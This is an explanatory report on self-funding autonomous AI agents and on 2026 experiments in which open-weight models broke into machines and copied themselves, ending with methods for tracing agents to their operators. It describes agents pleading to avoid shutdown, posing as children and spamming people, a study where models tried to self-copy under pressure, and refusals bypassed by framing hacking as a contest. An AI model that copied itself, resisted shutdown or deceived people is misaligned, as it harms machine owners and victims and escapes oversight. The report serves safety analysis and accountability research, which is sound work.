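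A person starts an Automaton by downloading and running the program. A setup wizard asks for a name, the creator's address and a "genesis prompt", which is the agent's first instruction. The program then generates a wallet on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people can hold and send money without a bank. Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the money in it.

The agent uses its wallet to sign in to Conway Cloud, a service that rents out servers and sells access to models. The models include closed ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The agent pays in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that agent wallets, automatic payments and wake-up timers already existed. Conway combined them so that an agent could buy computing without a person opening an account or passing an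 identity check. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* adds that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could do this at a meaningful scale.

After setup, the agent works much like an OpenClaw agent, with a loop, a timer and a SOUL.md file that it writes about itself. It can also edit its own code. A successful agent can copy itself by renting another server, funding a new wallet for the copy and writing the copy's first instruction.

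When an agent's credits run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. If its credits keep falling, it uses the model as little as possible while looking for "any path to revenue". It stops when its credits reach zero.

The phrase "any path to revenue" is in tension with Automaton's constitution, three laws that every agent passes on to its copies. The first forbids harm, including fraud and theft, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to live by honest work, and the third forbids deception. These laws are text, so they work only as well as the model follows them. An agent is not supposed to be able to change them, but a person who downloads the program can rewrite them before starting it.

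### The creator's instructions

The constitution does not rank the creator's instructions. It mentions the creator only in the third and lowest law, which grants the creator "full audit rights". These let the creator inspect what the agent has done but do not oblige the agent to obey. The same law warns against obeying strangers, which may imply that the creator's orders count for more. The README has no rule for what an agent should do when its creator tells it to stop.

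It also lists three commands for the creator, which show the agent's status, display its logs and add money. None of them stops the agent. A creator who runs the agent on their own computer can end it like any other program. If the agent runs on Conway Cloud, the creator needs access to the rented server or help from Conway to stop it.

"No human operator required" is therefore true, at most, of what happens after launch. Somebody has to start the first agent and give it a goal, and that person is its operator. But another agent starts each copy and writes its instructions, so the nearest person is whoever started the first agent, and that person may not know the copy exists.

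Conway Research also remains involved. Wen reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud, and whoever owns a server can switch it off. A wallet does not give an AI system the ability to make its own decisions or the ability to keep running when administrators want it to stop, which the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats as separate abilities.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project because such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, meaning that people would take longer to notice and correct mistakes. Nader Dabit, a software developer, replied that people had often moved cryptocurrency forward by releasing something strange before anyone saw the point. The reply is a fair defense of experimenting, but it does not address how anyone would correct an unwatched agent.

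### Definition and levels of self-sovereignty

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need in order to do what Automaton promises. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources. It plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces "without requiring ongoing human participation". The word "ongoing" matters, since it allows for a person who launches the agent and then leaves. Such an agent has four properties:

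- Operational independence: it can carry out tasks without a human watching in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money, computing and services to continue without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behavior, strategies or tools when conditions change.

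None of these properties depends on whether anyone can identify who launched the agent. A self-sovereign agent could have a famous creator who accepts responsibility for it but might be unable to stop it.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of progress toward an agent that runs without an operator. A Level 1 agent uses tools and completes long tasks, but a person supplies its accounts, computing and money. That person can end it by stopping the program or revoking its passwords. A Level 2 agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on a particular host or account. A Level 3 agent can copy itself to new machines, along with its keys and memory, so losing one machine no longer ends it. A Level 4 agent can also revise its strategies and code, test the changes and undo those that fail.

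Automaton has features from every level, including a wallet, self-copying and self-modification. But the levels are cumulative, so an Automaton funded by its creator's deposit has not reached Level 2, even if it can copy itself.

Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that keep the top-level objective a person gave them, such as making money, and change only how they pursue it. In a loose sense, a person can therefore keep directing such an agent long after they stop paying attention to it.

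### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period is at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(fees) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs cover outside tools, rented servers and storage, transactions, running the model, and repeating failed work.

Qu and colleagues cite a report by the developer MiniMax that its M2.5 model could run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. They also cite a builder's report that an AI agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. An agent with both those earnings and that model bill would have about $32 left for hosting, tools, fees and failed attempts.

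Thirty-two dollars could be enough for a small server and little else, but the example does not show that an agent can support itself for long. The earnings and the model bill come from different systems. The builder reported the earnings, and nobody knows what that agent cost to run or how much help it had. One good week is also weak evidence of expected revenue, because the blogging platform could have stopped paying or closed the account the week after. An agent that earned $200 in normal weeks and nothing while suspended could not cover even the model bill if it was suspended for more than about one week in six.

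An agent with a margin of $32 a week also cannot afford many mistakes such as paying twice for the same data. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), researchers gave agents wallets and had them buy data. When sellers asked the agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 encounters.

Qu and colleagues note that an agent does not have to be profitable at everything or all the time, which makes the condition easier to meet than it looks. It could do one kind of job that pays well and sleep when there is no work, so its model bill would be much smaller than $168.

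### What such agents have earned

The published accounts mostly describe agents that lose money. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on limited budgets for about twelve weeks to study lifelike behavior in the open world. An agent called Sami, whose username, samiopenlife, suggests that it may be one of the six, published its finances in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. Sami had a budget of $30 a day and earned the $50 from one job in the second week, which covered about 2% of its spending.

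Sami's problem was partly a lack of customers and partly a lack of access. One publishing platform banned its account and another suspended it, and neither gave a reason. One marketplace for agents rejected all of its bids, and another produced no jobs. Sami's post also asks readers to buy a $5 booklet, so it isn't a neutral source, but closed accounts are a plausible obstacle for any agent that needs to do business under its own name. Sami also had a human collaborator, whom it credited in an earlier post with the project's "vision and direction".

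Evidence from Conway Cloud is more limited. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an agent called Fortune Cat reported running there for more than 230 hours and having about $7.61 in credits. The balance does not show whether the money came from customers or from the person who set up the agent.

Another platform, build or die, lists 66 stopped agents in *The Graveyard*, typically because their deposits ran out. According to their entries, users ended some of the runs early. The list shows that people keep funding such agents, but not how many others succeeded.

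The largest experiment is iLands, a platform where people create agents that are supposed to earn enough to cover their costs. In a September statement shared by Smith (2026), its founder, Kaixin Tang, said that agents pay for their activity with credits worth about a tenth of a cent each, and that the average agent used 230 credits, or 23 cents, a day. Of more than 27,000 agents, only 173 had run out of credits and entered "Deep Rest", a suspended state from which they can recover.

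That low number does not mean the other agents were supporting themselves. New agents received between 3,000 and 10,000 credits, enough for 13 to 43 days at the average rate, so many had probably not yet spent their first allowance. Tang also wrote that the company was covering a lot of the cost.

A few iLands agents have had outside customers. One earned $25 for a history of a railroad tunnel, and another won a $105 contract to help a business appear in local searches, according to iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*. At 23 cents a day, $25 would run an average agent for more than three months, so the first agent may well have covered its own bill for a while, though the company sets the price. These agents were among the 20 featured on the platform, out of about 77,500 active in late October.

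Bronsdon (2026) describes being such a customer in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*. An agent called Sarah Kelly offered to write about what it cost to be an agent, and Bronsdon paid $5 for the article and $3 for a longer version. The agent wrote that it used between a few hundred and a few thousand credits a day, so the $8 would last between a few days and a few weeks. Bronsdon paid partly out of curiosity about agents earning money, and this kind of demand will probably shrink as such agents become more common.

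Qu and colleagues have assessed the evidence in different ways. In a fairly optimistic version of their paper, dated 16 March 2026, they write that agents in benchmarks can earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. They add that most of these tests involve one isolated task, whereas a working business has to deal with identity checks, hostile customers and changing prices.

The version dated 13 April finds only limited evidence that agents can support themselves over extended periods. It cites a benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. That result is from 2025, and agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so it is a poor guide to what a current model could earn. Agents also face closed accounts and a shortage of customers, which a better model would not automatically overcome.

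An agent can also outlast its operator without breaking even if somebody leaves it enough money. At $168 a week, $10,000 would pay for the model for more than a year. An analyst who waits for proof that an agent can support itself would overlook agents already running on savings, like the one in the hypothetical case of the freelancer who died.

### Copies and the persistence condition

Qu and colleagues also give a condition for when copying makes a line of agents hard to end:

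λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

For an agent to spread, its new working copies must start faster than others remove old ones. Suppose an agent has ten copies and starts three more each week. The number of copies grows if hosting companies remove two a week, but falls to zero in ten weeks if they remove four. Experiments have tested whether open-weight models can copy themselves.

The condition works best when copies fail independently, but often they would not. If every copy of an Automaton runs on Conway Cloud, one company could remove them all in a day, whatever the rates had been until then. Copies that use the same closed model also depend on its developer, while copies running open weights do not. Every copy adds to the total bill, so if the average copy loses money, making more of them uses up the savings sooner.

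Qu and colleagues respond to the general form of this objection, that cloud companies and governments will keep such agents under control. They argue that agents can spread across providers and countries, so central control affects how common they are but does not prevent them from existing. They are probably right that some agents would exist anyway, but how common these agents are and how long each one lasts also matter a great deal to a threat model.

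How copies handle their money affects which people stay involved. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the money goes | What the person who launched the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Each copy keeps what it earns | Neither income nor control |
| Shared wallet | All copies use one wallet | Income, and the power to starve the copies by withdrawing funds |
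| Two wallets | Each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one | Income, but less control |

They expect the two arrangements that pay the launcher to appear first, because people want to profit from what they build. Regular payments to a person would give investigators a possible lead. Automaton does not fit this prediction, because each of its copies gets its own wallet.

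An agent that adapts by keeping whatever methods earn the most may end up sending spam or committing fraud, even if its operator wanted neither. In a mild example, iLands agents sent so many unwanted offers that the philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails in a week. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that agents asked for $20 to avoid being shut down and sometimes pretended to be children. According to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026), Tang apologized to Sebo and said that a review had found no "human orchestration" behind the emails. But people had created the agents, and the company had made their continued operation depend on income. The company could also act on complaints, and it added an unsubscribe link.

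### Truth Terminal and its successors

Truth Terminal, one of the earliest and best-known agents with its own wallet, made its money by attracting attention. The artist Andy Ayrey launched it in June 2024 as a performance art experiment, a chatbot that posted absurd and provocative messages on Twitter. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that Truth Terminal asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Fans then created a cryptocurrency in its honor called GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1 billion.

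Andreessen's payment alone would pay for more than five years of running a model at $1 an hour. But it was a gift, and the rest of the money depended on speculation. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most have no source of income other than issuing or promoting a cryptocurrency.

Ayrey stayed involved, and as the sums grew, he considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. The plan suggests he still had considerable influence over Truth Terminal and thought it needed more human supervision. Hu and colleagues point out that this approach relies on a cooperative creator and that someone else could launch an agent without any oversight.

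Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analyzed ten recorded talks to find out why people launch them. Most interviewees were developers, founders or researchers in decentralized technology, so the study is better evidence of what builders hope for than of what their agents have achieved.

The builders' main motive was distrust of other people. Investors in a cryptocurrency fear that its creator will suddenly sell a large holding and leave everyone else with heavy losses. One interviewee said that people trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can make such a sale. Others wanted agents that no company could censor, or that could carry out an organization's decisions without anyone having to "wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction". For these builders, giving up control is the purpose of the design, so it is difficult to add an off switch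 later.

The usual way to give up control is to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside, and the processor can produce proof of which program is running. One interviewee's agent ran entirely in such an environment, and its developer could not open the agent's email or Twitter account. Unless the builder includes an off switch, nobody can access the program to stop it.

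Hu and colleagues conclude that no higher power can shut such agents down. Their own interviews suggest that this is too strong for most current agents. Several groups of people still have some power over them:

- Builders may keep a key for updates. The interviewee with the sealed agent also wanted "ultimate control over everything running inside", through one key, several keyholders or a vote.
- Hosts own the machines. A processor can keep its contents secret from the owner but cannot prevent the owner from unplugging it.
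- Suppliers provide models and data. One interviewee said that most agents collapse when they lose access to these.
- Holders of an agent's cryptocurrency can vote on its rules in some projects, or sell. On Spore.fun, a platform where agents create new agents, the server stops an agent whose market value falls for two weeks.

Each of these groups might be able to stop an agent, but it is unclear which of them would be responsible for it. Hu and colleagues list the original developer, the hosts, the holders and nobody as possibilities. But one interviewee's team considered itself legally responsible for its project's agent because it kept the agent running, even though someone else had launched the cryptocurrency linked to it.

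### When the responsible human disappears

The four questions have clear answers at Level 1 and become harder with each level.

| Level | Who permitted the use? | Who directs the agent? | Who can stop it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: depends on a sponsor | The operator | The operator | The operator or the host | The operator |
| 2: pays its own costs | The operator, at launch | The operator set the goal; the agent finds the work | The host, and the operator if they kept access | The operator, if others can find them |
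| 3: copies itself | The operator permitted the first agent, but perhaps not every copy | The original goal passes from copy to copy | Each host can stop the copies on its own machines | The first operator, if others can trace a copy back |
| 4: also adapts | As at Level 3, but its methods may be ones nobody considered | The original goal, pursued by changing methods | No single party | Possibly nobody |

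At Level 1, an absent operator is usually a temporary problem because the agent stops soon after the operator stops paying, though prepaid servers and large deposits can keep it running longer. At the higher levels, payments no longer depend on the operator, so there are several ways an agent can keep running with no human responsible for it.

In the first case, someone deliberately locks an agent in a sealed processor, gives it an independent wallet and keeps no key. A person who launches it under their own name can no longer stop the agent, but others can still identify and perhaps sue them. If the launch is anonymous, all three parts of the definition of a responsible human may be missing from the first day. Qu and colleagues doubt that legal liability would deter people who launch such agents, because it presupposes an identifiable owner who remains accountable. That is a good argument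 about anonymous launches, but a known company decides whether to launch while it still has control, and the threat of a lawsuit can influence that decision.

Operators can also lose interest in their agents. iLands describes an agent that co-founded a mutual-aid network for "abandoned Agents", with shared custody and a public record of donations. These agents are neglected rather than ownerless as long as iLands can suspend them and their creators can return. Neglect would be more serious for an agent running on several unconnected hosts, because no single host could see all of its activity. Even then, an operator who kept the passwords could return.

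If the operator dies, nobody will take over the agent unless an heir knows about it and can get into its accounts. The agent's money may legally belong to the estate, but the estate can't withdraw it without the wallet's key.

Lost keys have a similar effect while the operator is still alive. A customer who forgets a password can usually prove their identity to a hosting company, which can then restore access or shut down the server. Conway Cloud has no accounts or identity checks, a choice meant to free the agent from paperwork, and this would make recovery or shutdown much harder. Someone could admit to starting an agent and want to stop it, but have no way to prove it was theirs.

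An honest Level 4 agent could run on Qwen3 or Kimi K3 with nobody in charge and still have the developer's permission, because neither model's license requires human supervision. If an agent running on Kimi K3 committed fraud, it would break Moonshot's condition that use must be lawful, but so would an agent that committed fraud under a human operator.

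## Experiments in which open-weight models copied themselves

An agent that breaks into other people's machines doesn't have to earn or inherit money to rent servers, so it could keep running after its operator is gone. In 2026, three research groups tested whether open-weight models can spread this way. They used isolated networks or servers they had rented, and in every test of spreading, a person had told the model to spread.

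### From a break-in to a working copy

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on the separate skills that self-copying requires. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on new machines and keep access to them. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process in one run (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

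Each main run used two simulated machines on an isolated network. One held the agent and its model, and the second ran a website with a single security flaw. The agent was prompted to break into the second machine and then start another agent, which would install the model there. Nobody intervened after that. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered requests.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. It succeeded in nine of the other 47 (19%). The refusals offer little protection, because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

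The agent succeeded more often at breaking into the target than at copying the model. It gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs but started the second agent in only 15. The second agent found the model's files in 12 runs and transferred them in nine, and all nine copies worked. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out or models that ran out of room for text. That may explain the six runs that failed after the second agent started, but not the 15 in which the first agent gained full control and never started a second.

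A smaller and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%) on a single graphics processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this rapid improvement the only "genuinely new" part. Stronger open and closed models have come out since, so success rates in December 2026 are probably higher.

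### Copies that make more copies

To spread, a copy must be able to make another copy. Air and colleagues started new runs from a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which copied itself to the next target in 9% of runs. A copy from that stage succeeded in 6%. If each copy had only one try and never refused, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, though an agent that could retry would do better.

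Outside the simulated setting, Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain. From one prompt, it moved from a rented server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had set up each server to point to the next target. One completed run shows that such a chain is possible, but it is not enough to estimate a success rate.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a computer worm designed to spread through a whole network. Worms are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so fixing those flaws stopped them. This one used an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model was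 trained.

The researchers planted common security flaws on the test network's 33 machines, which included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of copies reached seven generations.

The worm copied itself to about 88% of the machines it controlled, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in nine of 30 cases in Palisade's tests. Two differences in design probably explain much of that gap. First, only machines with a suitable graphics processor had to run the worm's model, and copies on weaker machines sent their requests to those machines. Second, the researchers had given the worm tools for common tasks such as transferring files. In *Import AI 467*, Clark attributes the result to open-weight models combined with "a well-designed harness", meaning the program around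 the model.

### Television boxes and other cheap devices

Few machines on the internet have the powerful graphics processors that these models need. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could operate without such processors. They work at Anthropic but tested other developers' open-weight models.

In an Anthropic experiment, researchers first split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. At that speed, one attempt to set up a model on a new device would take 71 to 150 hours, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026), a Chinese news report.

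Such devices would be a poor source of computing power. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), another Chinese report, cites Kimwolf, a criminal network that took over more than two million devices. Together they would match about 40 high-end graphics processors, which would rent for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices that Air and colleagues quote. But a worm would be harder to stop on two million devices because nobody can switch them all off at once. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every four days and nobody removed any, a worm on 15 boxes would reach two million devices in about ten weeks.

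A separate experiment tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers put the worm on one computer and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not combine them.

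GLM-5.2 apparently installed a different, far smaller model, which 华尔街见闻 describes as having eight billion parameters. If that is right, GLM-5.2 showed that it could spread another model, but it did so without copying its own weights. The small copies would probably have stopped spreading without GLM-5.2, since models of that size failed the full test.

The devices also required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, said on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed", objecting to the open devices and the instruction to spread. The open devices are a serious limit on the result. The instruction matters less, because a criminal who built a worm would also tell it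 to spread.

Zhou and Freeman extended the past trend on a general capability index to predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The index is only indirect evidence about models' ability to copy themselves. The smallest models are still far less capable. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on the computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices, and it generated a message that it had switched on a garage light that does not exist.

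### What the laboratory conditions leave untested

None of these experiments tested how well a copy would survive attempts to remove it. Palisade's targets had no web application firewall or intrusion detection system, and each stored a password that gave access to the whole machine, which is rare on real websites. The prompt also named the target. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because a machine must be reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

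Two experiments worked around the shortage of hardware. In one, a worm queried a model on another machine, which makes weak machines depend on strong ones. In the other, a model ran split across television boxes, which is extremely slow. Neither experiment shows how long such an arrangement would last on devices that ordinary users restart, update and throw away.

A line of agents can persist only if new copies start faster than existing ones are removed. The experiments could not test this, because the longest runs lasted a week and nobody was removing copies during them. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, while the median company takes ten days to notice an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite. But transferring 119 gigabytes and keeping a graphics processor busy are easy to notice. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding,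 so a criminal's version might survive longer than theirs.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative". The two studies on that subject had conflicting results. The review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what the 2026 models can do. But its point that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly still applies. Such a test of a worm, for example, would mean releasing it onto the internet.

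The experiments also measured only whether models were able to copy themselves, not how inclined they were to do it. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations. They also cite a 2025 study in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when their work was under pressure and they had access to a group of servers. Someone who launches an agent without mentioning copying can't be sure that it won't copy itself.

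### Copying the weights or only the instructions

Who can stop a copy of an agent depends on whether the model's weights move to the new machine or only the text files that hold the agent's instructions and memory. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, but the text files could fit in an email.

| What the agent transfers | What the copy needs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
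| Weights, program and text files | Enough computing power to run the model | Whoever controls the machine |
| Program and text files, followed by a download of public weights | The same, plus a site that offers the weights | Whoever controls the machine; the site can only block the download |
| Program and text files only | A small computer and a constant connection to a model elsewhere | Whoever controls the machine, the connection or the model |

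Most successful copies in Palisade's experiments belong in the first row. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested it. Copies of Guan and colleagues' worm that run on weak machines belong in the third row, and so do copies of an Automaton agent that buy access to a model through Conway Cloud. Conway could stop the Automaton copies by refusing their requests, but stopping the worm's copies would require cutting them off from every infected machine that runs a model.

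An agent running on a closed model can't take the weights unless it steals them, but it can give its instructions to an open-weight model. Claude Opus 4.6 did something close to this when it installed Qwen. The copy would have the same task, notes and passwords but run on a different model, with different abilities and safety training. Whether it is still the same agent depends partly on how "agent" is defined. The task and passwords probably matter more to the owner of the next machine than which model is using them.

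Notes left by earlier copies can also make later copies more capable without any change to the weights. In Anthropic's tests, when small models left notes for their successors, the success rate on the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. An investigator who looked only for large transfers of weights would miss both the notes and any copy whose model runs on another machine.

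### Who permits, directs and can stop a copy

Qwen3's license allows copying regardless of whose machine the copy runs on, while a break-in would violate Kimi K3's license. With either model, the owner of a hijacked machine has not agreed to run the copy, and an investigator can establish that by asking the owner. Of the permissions an agent needs, the machine owner's is the most useful for recognizing a hijacking worm. It does not help recognize an agent that rents each new server honestly.

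In Palisade's chain of copies across four countries, each copy received the original prompt, so all of them worked toward the goal of whoever launched the chain. The model chose how to break into each machine.

Suppose three people each launch a worm with a built-in stop command. Ana's copies check for the command once an hour, and she reads the reports, so she controls her worm. Ben's copies also check every hour, but he neglects his worm, having forgotten about it months ago. Carl lost the key that makes his copies accept the command, so his worm has no operator who can stop it. The three worms could look identical to someone who finds a copy on a television box.

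In each case, the machine's owner can unplug it, but that removes only one copy. Air and colleagues warn of agents "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down". That description fits Carl's worm, but it would fit Ben's only while he had forgotten about it.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point where a system's developers can no longer reliably predict or steer it. Their review covers only cases that no human intended, so it excludes a deliberately launched worm even if its launcher later loses the means to stop it.

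### Responsibility for later copies

A person who launches an agent with an instruction to copy itself should be responsible for the copies, even a seventh-generation one, because they chose to make it spread. *United States v. Morris* suggests that it is not much of a defense that nobody directed the program after its release. Not knowing which machines the agent would enter is also a weak excuse, since the launcher built it to select them without human direction.

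Fault is harder to judge if nobody mentioned copying. In the invented case, the freelancer told an agent to find clients, and it copied itself only after the freelancer died. Whether the freelancer was at fault depends on what a careful person would have expected and how much access the agent had. Before 2026, the freelancer could have argued that no model could break into a machine and install itself there. The published experiments make that argument much weaker for anyone who gives a capable agent an unrestricted command line and no spending limit.

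Responsibility can also shift to other people. If a criminal finds one of Ana's copies, changes its instructions and uses it for fraud, the criminal becomes that copy's operator. Ana may still be to blame for releasing the worm, but her stop command may no longer work on that copy. The owner of an infected television box starts out as a victim. If an internet provider explains the problem and the owner leaves the box running, they are partly responsible for what it does next, because they know about the copy and can stop it.

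A copy's responsible human must be able to stop it, as well as being to blame for it. Even if Carl confessed and paid for the damage, his worm would still be ownerless because he couldn't stop it. The case would look settled in a threat model that recorded only legal liability, while the copies kept spreading.

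## Tracing an agent to a person

The victim of an AI agent usually learns what it did long before learning who runs it. To trace the action to a person, an investigator has to combine records from several companies, each of which holds part of the trail. If these searches often fail because operators can easily hide, an agent that nobody can trace probably still has an owner.

### From an action to a name

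Suppose the freelancer who told an agent to find clients is alive and in hiding, and a small firm has paid the agent's false invoice. The firm has the agent's email address, its messages and the details of the account that received the money. If the agent also visited the firm's website, the site's log contains a network address, and a public directory shows which company controls that address. That company is often a hosting provider, which knows which customer was using the address at the time.

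| Step | What the cheated firm can see | What the company with the records can see | What an authority with a court order can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | The address and the messages | Login times, network addresses, perhaps a phone number | The same records, if the company is within the court's reach |
| Network address | Which company controls it | Which customer used it at that time | The customer's details |
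| Hosting company | Its name and where to complain | The customer's account, payments and logins | Those records and a copy of the server's disk |
| Payment | The account or wallet that received the money | The account holder's identity documents, if it collects them | Transfers across several banks or exchanges |
| Model provider | Usually nothing, not even its name | The agent's inputs and outputs, and the account behind them | The same, once it knows which provider to ask |

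These records lead to accounts, which may not lead to a person. The freelancer could have opened the account under a false name or paid with a stolen card. If the agent runs on a hijacked machine, the network address leads to the machine's owner, who is another victim.

Payments are often a good lead because somebody has to fund the agent until it earns enough to cover its costs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) estimates that a very active agent could generate more than five million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. That is more than $2,000 a month, which is hard to pay without leaving some record. The paper also warns that an agent might take over other people's computers instead of paying.

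Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, consider these ordinary methods sufficient for individual incidents. They see the problem as volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organizations, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. This view is too optimistic about operators who take precautions. Hunt.io had the attackers' files from the intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry and still could not link the attackers to a known group, although it lacked a court's power to compel evidence.

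The model provider is the hardest company for an outsider to identify, because an email or a login attempt rarely shows which model produced it. The provider, in turn, can see the model's inputs and outputs but not what the agent then does elsewhere. In July 2026, Hugging Face had a record of the attack on its systems and OpenAI had records of the agents behind it, but it took days for anyone to connect the records.

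### How planted markers work

Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two sets of records by giving the agent something distinctive to read. They call this a canary. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorized body, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, puts a marker into something the agent will read and notes the time.
2. It sends the marker and a short time window to every model provider taking part.
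3. Each provider searches the text that its models received during that window.
4. A provider that finds matches ranks them and identifies the accounts. It can then warn or suspend a customer, or pass the results to the authority.

In the invoice case, the police could reply from the firm's email address and ask about a made-up reference code. The agent would send the message to its model, and the code would appear in the provider's log. This is harder with an agent that doesn't accept messages, because investigators have to predict where it will go next and leave markers there. If they guess wrong, they find nothing, but they do not incriminate anyone.

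An exact code works only if it reaches the model unchanged. An agent that summarizes its mail before reading it may lose the code, and an operator who wants to hide can remove it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers based on meaning or style, such as a particular topic or an angry tone. Many innocent conversations contain one of these markers, so the authority picks several at random from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

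The method requires the provider to keep logs, link them to accounts and hide the search from the customer. Other customers do not have to register anything, and the authority does not get to read their unrelated sessions.

### Success and error rates

The researchers tested the method on three kinds of agent. For chat agents, they generated 200,000 artificial conversations. For agents that collect web pages, they planted markers in 10,000 real pages and used about 200,000 others for comparison. They also built a hacking agent on the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B and gave it fifteen practice websites to break into. They did not test the method on a commercial provider's logs or against real operators.

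When an exact code reached the model, the search always found it. Some codes disappeared when another model first extracted the web page's text, but the eight kinds that survived most often each got through more than 60% of the time.

Markers based on meaning were less precise. The table shows the results when researchers planted five of them. "Reworded" means that a filter paraphrased everything before the agent's model read it. "Targeted" means that the filter had the full list of possible markers, with no indication of which five the researchers had chosen, and rewrote any it found.

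| Agent | Markers needed for a match | Found, no filter | Found, reworded | Found, targeted | Unmarked cases wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Chat | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low error rate produces many false matches when a provider has many customers. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the time window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches. Planting nine markers and requiring six for a match reduced the error rate to 0.20%, or 20 false matches, but the search then found only 79.0% of the marked conversations.

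The search therefore produces a list of suspects, and one match is not enough to justify suspending an account. Investigators could repeat the search with new markers while the agent is still answering. If chance matches in the two rounds were independent, about two of the 150 innocent conversations would match again.

The success rates for web and hacking agents may also be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text to analyze. The researchers did not correct for this.

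### How an operator might escape

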